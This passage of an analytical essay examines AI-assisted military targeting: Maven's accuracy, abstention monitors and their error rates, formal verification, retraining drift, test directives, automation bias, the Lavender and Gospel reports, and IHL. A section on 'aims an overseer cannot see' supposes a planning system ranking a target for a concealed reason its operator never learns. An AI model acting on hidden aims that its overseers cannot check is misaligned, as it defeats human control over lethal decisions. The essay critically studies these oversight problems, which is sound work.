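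The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to the summary in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven correctly identified objects in tests about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The Bloomberg report is also the source of the widely repeated figure of 30% or less for Maven's accuracy in bad conditions. Most accounts attribute that figure to snow, but *‘We want to use it for everything’* links it to deserts such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. Without the original test records, nobody outside the program can tell how many pictures of snow or sand were used to calculate the figure.

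Manson's book adds newer figures, though they describe events from several years ago. The models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where the objects were different and people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or tell intact tanks from ones with their turrets blown off, so they could not assess battle damage. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30%. The Americans collected satellite images of the Russian columns on the road to Kyiv and had the suppliers retrain the models, sometimes overnight. The scores then began to recover.

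It is less clear how far they recovered. *Point, click, destroy* reports that, long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, searching an area 20 kilometres square would give 4,000 false detections. Reviewing them would take 50 hours at 45 seconds each, the pace that one targeting officer claimed for Maven.

The Maven team found it hard to decide whether the algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. It also argued that the comparison was unfair, since software can search areas that no group of analysts could cover. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a satellite company's estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. The Modern War Institute (2026) writes that algorithms can exceed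 people at finding patterns at scale, "but not necessarily in accuracy". An analyst who misses nothing in one image but never opens the other ten thousand may well find fewer tanks than a mediocre model. This supports using the model as a search tool whose detections people then check, but not using it in a weapon that attacks whatever the model detects.

CSIS says that Maven has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but it gives no accuracy figure for the present system. It reports that in those exercises a cell of about 20 people matched the output of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This comparison measures output per person, not whether the labels were correct. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that more than 100,000 personnel now use the system.

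Software on board drones has a weaker record. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses an attempt to adapt Maven's algorithms to recognise Chinese warships from drones. The algorithms sometimes recognised a destroyer, and the team showed this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Yet Manson says that target recognition on these drones has not succeeded, partly because the software is difficult to fit to many different platforms and the algorithms arrive late. On a boat with a single camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

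### Monitors that make a system abstain

A map would have shown that a drone was over the Philippines and not Afghanistan, and a weather report would have shown the snow. A separate program, called a monitor, can make such checks automatically. It compares current conditions with the model's test conditions and makes the system abstain if they differ too much. A munition would then not attack, and a decision-support system would pass the image to an analyst without a label.

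The simplest monitors check measurements that the network doesn't use, such as position, season, altitude or the radar's angle. Shaya proposed this for radar images. Others check the sensor, for example whether spray has blurred part of the picture. These checks are readable, and their errors have little in common with the network's. But they can't catch an unfamiliar object in a familiar place, such as the tank without its turret.

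Engineers usually detect unfamiliar objects by examining the network itself. One method takes the numbers that the network computes just before its class scores and measures how far they are from those for the training pictures. Another trains several networks from different random starting points and abstains when they disagree. Both methods can fail for the same reason as the classifier. If a network has learned to recognise dirt tracks instead of trucks, a tractor on a dirt track produces familiar numbers, and several networks that have learned the same shortcut will agree that it is a military vehicle.

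A monitor also makes errors. If 50 of 1,000 objects are of types absent from the training set, a monitor that rejects 5% of familiar objects and 70% of unfamiliar ones would reject about 48 familiar objects and 35 unfamiliar ones, and let 15 unfamiliar objects through. Engineers could make it strict enough to catch 45 of the 50, but it might then reject 190 familiar objects. The 70% rate is measured on unfamiliar objects that testers thought to include, so it may not hold for others.

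Abstaining has different consequences for different weapons. A loitering munition that doesn't attack has wasted a flight. A ship's gun that abstains because an incoming missile looks unusual may let the missile sink the ship, so its designers will be tempted to set the monitor to flag fewer inputs. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs also won't prevent a model from mistaking a civilian truck of a familiar type on a familiar road for a target, which may be the most common error.

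### What a proof can cover

Testing covers only some inputs, but formal verification uses mathematics to show that a property holds for every input within stated limits. It treats the network's weights as an exact formula, so nobody has to know what the weights mean.

A tiny network shows how this works. It has two inputs, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1. One hidden unit computes *x* − *y* and the other *x* + *y* − 1, and both replace negative results with zero. The output is the sum of the two units. Each unit can reach 1, so a quick estimate shows only that the output is never above 2. Going through the cases gives a better limit:

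- If both units are positive, the output is 2*x* − 1, which is at most 1.
- If only one is positive, the output is *x* − *y* or *x* + *y* − 1, and each is at most 1.
- If neither is positive, the output is 0.

The output therefore never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many possible inputs. But each hidden unit doubles the number of cases to check, so a network with 300 units has 2^300 cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Practical methods avoid most of these cases by showing that some units are always positive, or always zero, within the stated limits.

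The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Engineers first stored its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, which was too large for some aircraft computers, so they trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table in under three megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

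Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). They proved that a network never rates "clear of conflict" as the best advice when another aircraft is almost straight ahead, between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and flying towards the drone. This held for all 42 networks they checked for this property. After about eleven hours of computing, their solver found an input that broke a different rule, about keeping to earlier advice when the aircraft are far apart in height. On another property, the solver ran out of time.

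Finding the violation was as useful as the proofs, because random testing could easily have missed it. But the proofs cover only the network. If the radar reports the wrong distance, they cover the network's response to that wrong distance. The Patriot software mislabelled the Tornado while following its criteria correctly, so a proof that it followed them would have succeeded.

Nobody can write a similar property for "this is a civilian bus". The collision property works because each of its conditions limits a meaningful quantity, such as a distance of at least 1,500 feet. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and high gives a network 150,528 brightness values, and no one knows how to state which combinations show a bus. The word "civilian" adds the earlier problem that a sensor doesn't record how people use a vehicle.

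For image networks, engineers can prove a much weaker property called local robustness. They take one picture and show that changing any or all of its pixels by up to, say, two brightness levels doesn't alter the label. For that picture, this rules out the kind of nearly invisible alteration that made a network label a shark as a scuba diver. The proof doesn't cover snow or a different viewing angle, and it is equally valid if the network has labelled a bus as a tank.

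Proofs may be more useful for the software around the network. "Never engage outside this area", "never engage after noon" and "never engage more than ten times" are conditions on a few numbers, and engineers can write the code for them simply enough to verify it. The UN group's draft lists the same kinds of limit. A proof that the weapon obeys them doesn't show which vehicles it will attack inside the area, but it does show that the number is limited, as long as the weapon's clock and position readings are right.

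### Models that change after the test

Each of these results applies only to the set of weights that was tested. Suppliers retrained Maven's models overnight for Ukraine. The retraining almost certainly improved the models, but earlier test results no longer described the versions in use.

A better model can still make new mistakes. Suppose an old version wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 civilian vehicles and a new one flags only 10, four of which were among the old 20. The error rate has halved, but the new version flags six vehicles that the old one labelled correctly. Staff who know the old model's typical mistakes would not expect these six.

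Testing many versions also makes lucky results likely. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the Americans narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for Ukraine in 2021 and 2022. If each of 1,500 models had a true error rate of 2%, about three or four would get through 300 trials without an error by chance. The testers would then report an error rate below 1% for models whose true rate is 2%. Public accounts don't explain how the Americans made their selection. Careful testers avoid the problem by testing the selected models again on new pictures. Each round of testing needs pictures that no developer has already used to improve a model, and these can run out over months of rapid updates.

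Manson uses the term "algorithmic drift" for the tendency of algorithms to become less accurate over time. A model with fixed weights can become less accurate when the enemy paints its vehicles, receives new ones or moves to another region. The remedy is to keep testing the model on recent pictures whose correct labels people have established by other means. This is hard during a war, because nobody may ever learn what was in a vehicle that a strike destroyed.

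Some systems could update their own weights after deployment. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* distinguishes these continual-learning systems from static ones, which learn only from fixed data. A certificate shows that a system met its requirements under specified conditions at one time, so it starts to lose its value as soon as a weapon that keeps learning enters use. An enemy could also influence what the weapon learns by affecting what its sensors record. The article notes that two drone attacks reported in Ukraine in 2026, in which the drones apparently chose targets without a human operator, did not involve weapons that were learning on the battlefield. The danger is therefore still a future one, although suppliers already retrain models routinely.

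### American and British test guidance

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, in its January 2023 version. It requires testers to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for input, which is a form of the abstention described above. The directive also requires new testing after changes to the system's operating state, including changes caused by machine learning. Read strictly, that would make learning in use impractical, because every update would require new testing.

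The directive sets no maximum error rate and requires only that systems be robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures". This sensibly leaves room for judgment about different weapons, but a test of 300 trials and one of 30,000 could both satisfy it. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so software that proposes targets to people, such as Maven, probably falls outside it. However, General Chris Donahue, who expanded Maven's use in Ukraine, agreed with Manson that it was a weapons system, Kraus reports.

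Two newer American documents deal specifically with testing AI. A Pentagon manual of December 2024 covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and a guidebook of February 2025 covers testing during development. There may be too few people to apply them, because in May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing cut to about 45 staff, roughly half its previous size.

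Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, in November 2024. It puts into practice five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. Another requires the people concerned to have an appropriate understanding of a system and its outputs, so good test results alone are not enough. Under the directive, teams are expected to manage risks throughout a system's life. Like the American directive, it sets no numerical threshold.

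Both countries ask testers to predict how a system will behave in war, but the tools for this are immature. A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) finds that the US defence department has done little systematic work to identify and understand the errors AI makes when it moves to a new domain, and is not on course to develop tools for predicting the effects of AI decisions in combat. It concludes that without such tools nobody could responsibly authorise AI for uses such as a network that links sensors directly to weapons.

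## The person who approves or supervises an attack

Testers can't reliably foresee how a model will behave in combat, so armed forces rely on people to catch the mistakes that testing missed. A person may approve each attack, watch a system that attacks by itself and stop it if necessary, or set limits before launch. How much protection this gives depends on what the person can see, how much time they have, and whether they have information the model lacked.

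### What the operator sees

A typical display shows a video frame or satellite image with a box around an object, plus a label and sometimes a score. Suppose the box surrounds a truck beside a farm, with the label "military vehicle, 0.93". The operator can immediately see that the object is a truck. To judge whether it is military, they may need to see its markings or cargo, and a thermal image taken from several kilometres away may show neither. To judge whether to attack it, they also need to know who is inside and who is nearby.

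The model's confidence score helps little unless testers have checked its calibration on similar images. To overrule the label confidently, the operator needs information from outside the image, such as an hour of earlier video, a radio report that a local farmer moves grain in a truck like this, or the knowledge that this model often flags trucks on dirt tracks. Rejecting a flag may also be harder to justify than approving one, because the operator can point to the label after a wrong approval but may have to explain to a commander why a real enemy truck escaped.

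On the road where 1% of traffic was military, the classifier produced 590 flags, of which 95 were right. The table assumes that a reviewer approves all 95 and varies only how many of the 495 wrong ones they catch:

| Share of wrong flags rejected | Wrong flags approved | Share of approved flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 495 | 16% |
| 50% | about 248 | 28% |
| 80% | 99 | 49% |
| 95% | about 25 | 79% |
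| 99% | about 5 | 95% |

A reviewer who catches four wrong flags in five sounds careful, but about half of the attacks they approve would be on civilian vehicles.

Catching 99% of them takes time. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* quotes the retired US admiral Mark Montgomery as saying that the military processes roughly a thousand potential targets a day and strikes most of them, with a human still in the loop. One targeting officer claimed a pace of 45 seconds per target for Maven. At that pace, reviewing a thousand targets takes 12.5 hours. At half an hour each, it takes 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. A large armed force could staff those shifts, so a 45-second review is largely a choice about staffing and tempo when the target will still be there the next day.

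### Approving, supervising and setting limits

Whether a person must approve attacks or can only stop them matters most when there are too many to examine. Suppose a system proposes 300 attacks in an hour and the operator needs 20 seconds to judge each one. The operator can judge only 180. The other 120 don't happen if every attack needs approval, but they go ahead unexamined if the system attacks unless somebody stops it. A ship's crew facing incoming missiles may reasonably prefer a system that fires unless stopped, because a single missed missile can sink the ship. Such a system is much harder to justify for attacks on trucks or people, where the worst result of waiting is usually that a target escapes.

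Supervising a system that is usually right is difficult. If a weapon makes one mistake in 200 engagements, its supervisor has only a few seconds to notice that mistake among about 199 correct engagements. The supervisor can prevent a mistaken attack only if the error is visible before impact. The Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute, and nothing on their screen distinguished the Tornado from a missile.

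A requirement to approve each attack can weaken under pressure. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, predicts that people working at machine speed will try to reduce the delay by bundling decisions, deferring too much to the AI's recommendations or changing the system's parameters without permission. The prediction about bundling seems plausible. An operator who approves forty targets with one click is no longer reviewing each target and has in effect set a limit, such as "whatever this model flags in this valley with a score above 0.9", without the care that a commander would normally put into choosing one.

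Someone who sets limits in advance does not see individual targets. They need to know what else moves through the area and how often the model is wrong there, and they can usually take hours to find out, while the operator has 45 seconds. But conditions may change after launch, for example if families start to flee along the road. Armed forces can combine the approaches, for instance by restricting a weapon to a small area and requiring approval for each attack.

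### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known reports of very short approval times come from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, software that used surveillance data to rate almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

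According to the officers, Lavender's inputs included membership of a chat group with a known militant and frequent changes of phone and address. Although Lavender doesn't label pictures, the officers, like an operator looking at a box on a screen, received a label and had to decide whether to act on it.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. The officers said the army had checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand, found about 90% correct, and then allowed staff to adopt its lists without examining why the software had chosen each person. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

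Checking a person's sex would catch only the women among those wrongly marked. The officers said the software sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Many of these people would have been men. To overrule Lavender, an officer would have needed to see what had raised the rating, for example the phone, and then find out who was now using it. At half an hour per name, checking 37,000 names would have occupied about 80 officers for a month, which is a lot of work but feasible for an army at war.

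The Gospel, another Israeli system, proposes buildings and other structures as targets instead of people. In November 2023, the military wrote on its website that the system produced targets at a fast pace and that the goal was "a complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said earlier that such software produced 100 targets in a day, whereas staff had once found 50 in Gaza in a year. Reports on the Gospel give no figure for approval time like the 20 seconds reported for Lavender.

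Complete agreement between the analysts and the software is an odd goal for a safeguard, because it could mean either that the software is excellent or that the analysts have stopped checking. An army could tell these apart by planting recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many its analysts approve.

The Israeli military denied the central claims about Lavender. It said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom the military may attack. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the conditions of international law and the military's own directives.

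The two accounts conflict over whether Lavender rated people. Both could be partly right about the checks, since written rules may require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. The officers spoke anonymously, and the military has not published records that would show how long approvals took. *Israel's use of AI in war*, a commentary from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, asks whether developers are building systems that people will use without question, however accurate they are. It warns that people who rubber-stamp a machine's output only appear to be in control.

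### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, note that it can occur even when a person has information that contradicts the machine. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes it as a greater military risk than autonomy. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgment.

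Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant judged whether ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, with 10 seconds for each easier picture and 7 for each harder one. After most answers, a human analyst or an AI algorithm offered a recommendation, which the experimenters made right or wrong at random, and the participant could then change the answer. The experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

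Participants switched their answers 23% of the time. This understates how readily they deferred to the adviser, because they had no reason to switch when it agreed with them. If the advice was right half the time, it contradicted about half of the first answers, regardless of how accurate the participant was. If people switched only when contradicted, they did so in nearly half of those cases. Harder pictures raised switching towards the AI by about 3.5 percentage points, while describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by 1.7 points.

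Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The estimated chance that participants would change their answer on the AI's advice was 20% for those with the lowest score, rose to 25% for those with slightly higher scores, and fell to 16% at the top of the scale. If this pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make them more inclined to defer to a machine. However, few participants had scores near the top, and the experiment didn't vary people's background in AI, so other differences between them may explain part of the pattern.

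It is also unclear how much of the switching was a mistake. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, the average participant identified 2.65 of five aircraft correctly (53%), hardly better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to follow a well-tested adviser. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute for military personnel because relatively junior personnel do this kind of identification. But trained personnel should do much better than 53% on clear pictures, and they may have seen their system fail. The experiment is better evidence of how inexperienced people respond to advice than of how a targeting officer would.

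In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues published two studies that came closer to a decision to kill. Participants in simulated drone strikes had to remember whether a briefly shown target was an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their choice in more than half of the cases. Someone who is right 70% of the time without the robot, and gives way in 60% of such disagreements, would be right only 58% of the time with it. Here too the participants were not trained operators, and no lives were at stake.

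The broadest evidence comes from outside the military. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It expresses differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) so that results from different tasks can be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. In tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a target reviewer does, that shortfall was 0.27.

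The average combines two opposite results. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. At identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is worse than if they had accepted all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when to trust the AI.

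By this reasoning, army analysts who identified objects correctly 84% of the time should have improved on Maven's 60%, provided they had as much time to review its labels as to do their own work. A reviewer who is worse than the model at telling two trucks apart will probably make its labels worse, but may still improve the decision to attack by knowing that a wedding is taking place nearby. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving people and machines separate parts of a task, although only three of the experiments did so, and the small average gain in those three was not statistically significant. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* likewise argues that having a human in the loop sometimes works less well than having none. This supports removing people from some recognition tasks, but not from the judgment about civilians, which a classifier doesn't make.

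### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Many developers hope that showing reviewers why a model gave its output will help them review it better. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together, and they suggest researchers should give both less attention. But the average covers many kinds of explanation and task, and results varied so much between experiments that some explanations could be useful and others harmful.

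DARPA ran the largest programme on this question from 2017 to 2021. Eleven research teams built explanation methods and tested them on more than 12,000 people, most of them unsupervised online volunteers. In the programme's retrospective, David Gunning, Eric Vorm and colleagues reported that people preferred systems that explained their outputs, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help. The effort of interpreting explanations could also cancel the benefit. Some teams found that explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong.

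This last finding is the most encouraging for targeting, but it came from a programme that assessed its own methods. The preference for explanations is weak evidence that they prevent errors, because people may like an explanation that makes them too confident.

In 2025, Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues reported an experiment in which 308 people answered ordinary questions with help from a language model. When the model added an explanation, people relied more on its answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The experiment did not involve sensor data, and few public experiments have tested explanations on trained military operators.

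These results make sense if an explanation helps only when it points to something the person can check independently. A person can open and read a source, or see an inconsistency on the page. In a targeting display, an operator could check "reference image taken three years ago", while a warm-coloured patch over the truck mostly shows the operator where to look. A good test would give trained operators a mixture of right and wrong labels, with and without explanations, and count how many wrong ones they approved. Asking them how much they trusted the system would not show whether the explanations helped them catch errors.

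### Aims that an overseer cannot see

The neuroscientist Uri Maoz makes a more radical objection, which applies even to an alert operator with plenty of time. In *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra* (2026), an essay in the Italian edition of MIT Technology Review, he argues that people's ability to intervene in a war based on AI is an illusion, because nobody fully understands how the AI works internally. He describes an "intention gap" between what a system calculates and what an overseer can understand before the attack.

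Suppose a planning system ranks an ammunition store first on a list of targets because a fire there would spread to nearby housing and tie up the enemy's emergency services. The operator verifies that the target is an ammunition store and approves the strike, but would have rejected the plan had they known the reason for the ranking. Checking the target's label could not have revealed that reason.

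This objection applies most strongly to systems that plan or rank, including language models, whose written reasons may omit what determined their output. It applies less to an ordinary image classifier, which has nothing resembling an aim. However, a classifier that relies on a shortcut can also be right for a bad reason that its overseer can't see.

*Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that researchers should study the insides of these models but argues that the word "intention" misdescribes them. It proposes dividing a targeting system into small parts and testing each one publicly, under realistic conditions and against adversaries. One part might only flag out-of-date reference data. Armed forces would use a part only if it did better than the people who do the same job now. The reply also points out that an officer who authorises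 a Tomahawk strike has to know what the missile can do and how it fails, but need not understand its guidance algorithm.

The reply's main example is the strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab on the first day of the 2026 war, which it says killed more than a hundred children after analysts relied on outdated intelligence. A check on the age of the data might well have caught the error. However, the reply assumes that a model helped select the school, though its only evidence is that US Central Command used AI tools to process intelligence during the campaign. It also notes that human analysts, lawyers and commanders approved the strike.

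Measuring error rates is a better basis for policy than trying to read a machine's intentions, but it doesn't fully answer Maoz. An officer who knows that one label in ten is wrong still doesn't know whether a particular label is. The comparison with the Tomahawk is also limited, because the distance by which the missile tends to miss its aim point can be measured in tests and changes little with what is there. A classifier's errors depend heavily on the scene, so a rate measured in a desert may be wrong in a town. Knowing what a model responds to would help an officer predict where its error rate will change, even if the model has no intentions.

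### Wood's doubts about explanations in combat

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations are much more valuable to the engineers who design and repair a system than to the people who use it in battle. He points out that many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and that their users need to predict what the weapon will do. If nobody supervises a weapon after launch, nobody will read its explanations during the mission. An explanation before launch would have to cover every object, angle and temperature that the weapon might encounter, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete.

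When a person supervises an attack, an explanation may mislead them. Wood cites an example from Rudin in which an image classifier was given a photograph of a dog. The heat map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the one for "transverse flute", so a map that seems to justify the right label would also seem to justify an absurd one. A richer explanation would avoid this but might take longer to read than combat allows. Wood also fears that armed forces will treat explainability as a formality, and assign people to a system after training them only on a similar one.

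Wood's main example is Iran Air Flight 655. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system was probably opaque to its crew in practice, but nothing suggests that it was opaque in principle. He blames poor teamwork between the crew and the system and between different units, and thinks better communication would have prevented the shootdown.

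The case only partly supports Wood. The US Navy's inquiry found that the system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. As Wood argues, nobody needed an explanation of Aegis to see that those accounts conflicted. But a display that showed "climbing" prominently beside the label might have helped, and that is a kind of explanation because it gives the person a reading that counts against the label. Wood's objections apply more strongly to heat maps and long accounts of a model's reasoning than to one or two checkable facts.

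Wood's argument about weapons that nobody supervises also seems too broad. An explanation can be useful before launch without covering every possible object. If engineers discover that a network relies on dirt tracks, a commander who is told this can exclude farmland from the weapon's area. Wood would count the discovery as part of design, but the commander sets the resulting limit and will choose a better one if they know the reason for it.

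### Judgment as a limited resource

Wood and Rebera argue that experienced people notice what matters in a situation without applying a rule, and that nobody could program this ability into a machine. For example, a person might hesitate to attack an enemy soldier who is bathing or sitting in the sun. Soldiers can also apply this ability to the system itself and learn when it is near the limits of what it can do.

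Their most distinctive idea is that judgment is a resource that people use up. Fatigue, stress and too many decisions deplete it, and rest restores it. From this they derive the rule that, by default, commanders should not use an opaque system. A commander should consider one only if she would otherwise run out of the judgment she needs for the decisions ahead, and if simpler systems and other people can't take over enough of the work.

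Wood and Rebera imagine a commander who can handle the threats she faces now but not a second front. She might then let an opaque system launch interceptors against incoming missiles and keep decisions about other targets for herself. If she still has plenty of capacity for judgment at the end of the day, she delegated too much. Wood and Rebera think that delegating only as much as necessary would also protect skills that people lose when a machine always does the work. Superiors should withdraw the choice of what to delegate from anyone who lacks the character or the knowledge to make it.

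The rule usefully makes someone justify each use of an opaque system, but it has weak points. Tired people often misjudge how tired they are, so the commander may not notice that her judgment is failing until it has failed. If she has used nearly all her capacity for judgment by evening, she has little left for an unexpected attack at night. Elsewhere, the paper gives a broader exception to the default, for opaque systems that clearly improve outcomes, streamline processes or reduce the resources needed. Almost every supplier of military software would claim at least one of these benefits.

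Good character also can't supply missing information. An honest and experienced officer who sees an old satellite image with no sign of a school will probably approve the target. The officer may be more likely to ask how old the image is, but only if the pace of work allows it. Wood and Rebera offer no experiments, and they present trained judgment as one layer of protection alongside technical and institutional ones. That claim is easier to accept than the idea that judgment can make up for opacity.

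### Handlers instead of users

The people who supervise an opaque system might learn to predict it as a dog handler learns to predict a dog. In his 2024 article, Wood writes that he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his Labrador, Buddy, each of which calls for a different response. A stranger who had read his descriptions would still see only a dog sniffing. Handlers of military dogs can't read their animals' minds, but they know when a dog is likely to misbehave. In his 2026 paper on trust and teaming, Wood develops this into a model for AI and says people should be "handlers" of opaque systems instead of users.

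A handler would start working with the system while engineers were still training it. They would learn what data it was trained on, watch its mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field, the handler would decide whether conditions were safe enough to use it, and would be responsible for what it did. Afterwards, the handler would help the engineers find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining.

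Wood acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. A dog may bite out of fear, while an AI system may fail because of corrupted training data or electronic interference, and the same fault can spread through a network to many weapons at once. Soldiers may also become too attached to their machines. He cites reports of a bomb-disposal soldier who brought in a broken robot with tears in his eyes, and of another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve one. He suggests pairing the handler with the software and treating each drone that carries it as replaceable.

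The most useful feature of the model is that handlers see errors themselves before anyone's life depends on noticing one. Automation bias should be weaker in someone who has spent weeks making the system fail, although nobody seems to have tested this with targeting software. That experience would also give the operator at the farm some of the outside information needed to overrule a label, such as the system's tendency to flag trucks on dirt tracks.

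Three features of current military AI make the comparison with dog handlers hard to apply. First, suppliers retrain or replace the models so often that the version an operator knows may no longer exist. Second, a system like Maven has too many users for most of them to have taken part in its training. Third, operators may not find out when they were wrong. A dog handler sees what the dog does, but an operator who approves a strike on a building may never learn who was inside. People who don't learn of their mistakes can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

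The handler model therefore suits a small team with one weapon, stable software and regular exercises better than a headquarters that approves a thousand targets a day. Even in such a team, a handler can learn that snow confuses a network but cannot learn to recognise a picture that someone has altered invisibly to change its label. Wood writes that explanations might help handlers or dull their intuitions, and that only thorough research on real teams can settle which. Researchers could plant the same errors for handlers and for operators with ordinary training, give explanations to some of each, and compare how many errors each group missed.

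## Legal review and the dispute over requiring explanations

Experiments can show whether explanations help operators catch errors, but they can't determine whether a state should have to provide them. IHL requires attackers to know certain things before they attack, and an opaque model may leave them unable to. No treaty in force mentions explaining a weapon's output. States argued at the UN in Geneva over whether a new text should do so, and in September 2026 they apparently removed the disputed words.

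### What the rules on attacks require

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties. The United States is not a party, but it accepts many of the same rules as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and consider it law.

Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at military objectives. The protocol also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited. A commander can obey these rules with a weapon that nobody understands, provided she can predict what it will hit. In case of doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house or school has no military use. To apply this rule to a model's label, they need to know how likely the label is to be wrong.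 The protocol sets no numerical threshold for doubt, so a confidence score of 0.93 is not automatically enough. An error rate from tests on similar scenes would help more than an explanation that may not reflect how the model produced the label.

Proportionality prohibits an attack if the civilian harm the attackers expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. This judgment also depends on a prediction. Explaining why a model labelled an object "armoured vehicle" would add almost nothing to the judgment, because the label contains no information about nearby civilians, such as a family in the house behind the vehicle.

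The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and to cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. Choosing a weapon depends on predicting its effects, while verifying and cancelling require facts about the particular object. Knowing that a model mislabels one object in twenty does not tell the attacker whether it has mislabeled this one. An explanation can help if it points to something she can check, such as a gun barrel, but so could a second sensor or a call to someone in the village.

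### One classifier in one valley

Suppose a commander wants to send ten loitering munitions into a valley where reconnaissance has found 20 armoured vehicles and about 30 civilian ones. Each munition carries the same opaque network, dives on a vehicle that the network labels "armoured vehicle", and cannot be recalled. In summer tests in open country, the network gave that label to 95% of armoured vehicles and 0.05% of civilian ones.

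On those figures, the network would flag 19 armoured vehicles and, on average, 0.015 civilian ones. If each munition selects a flagged vehicle at random, the chance that any of the ten munitions hits a civilian vehicle is below 1%. A lawyer could reasonably accept this under the rule of distinction without knowing how the network works.

If the false-positive rate in snow is 2%, the network flags 0.6 civilian vehicles on average, and about 3% of the munitions would hit one. That is roughly one civilian vehicle for every three operations of this kind. If nobody has tested the network in snow, the commander doesn't know this rate. An explanation of each output would not help her, because the munition explodes seconds after the output. Knowing in advance that the network relies on the contrast between a warm vehicle and the ground would help, because she would then expect the weather to affect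 its accuracy.

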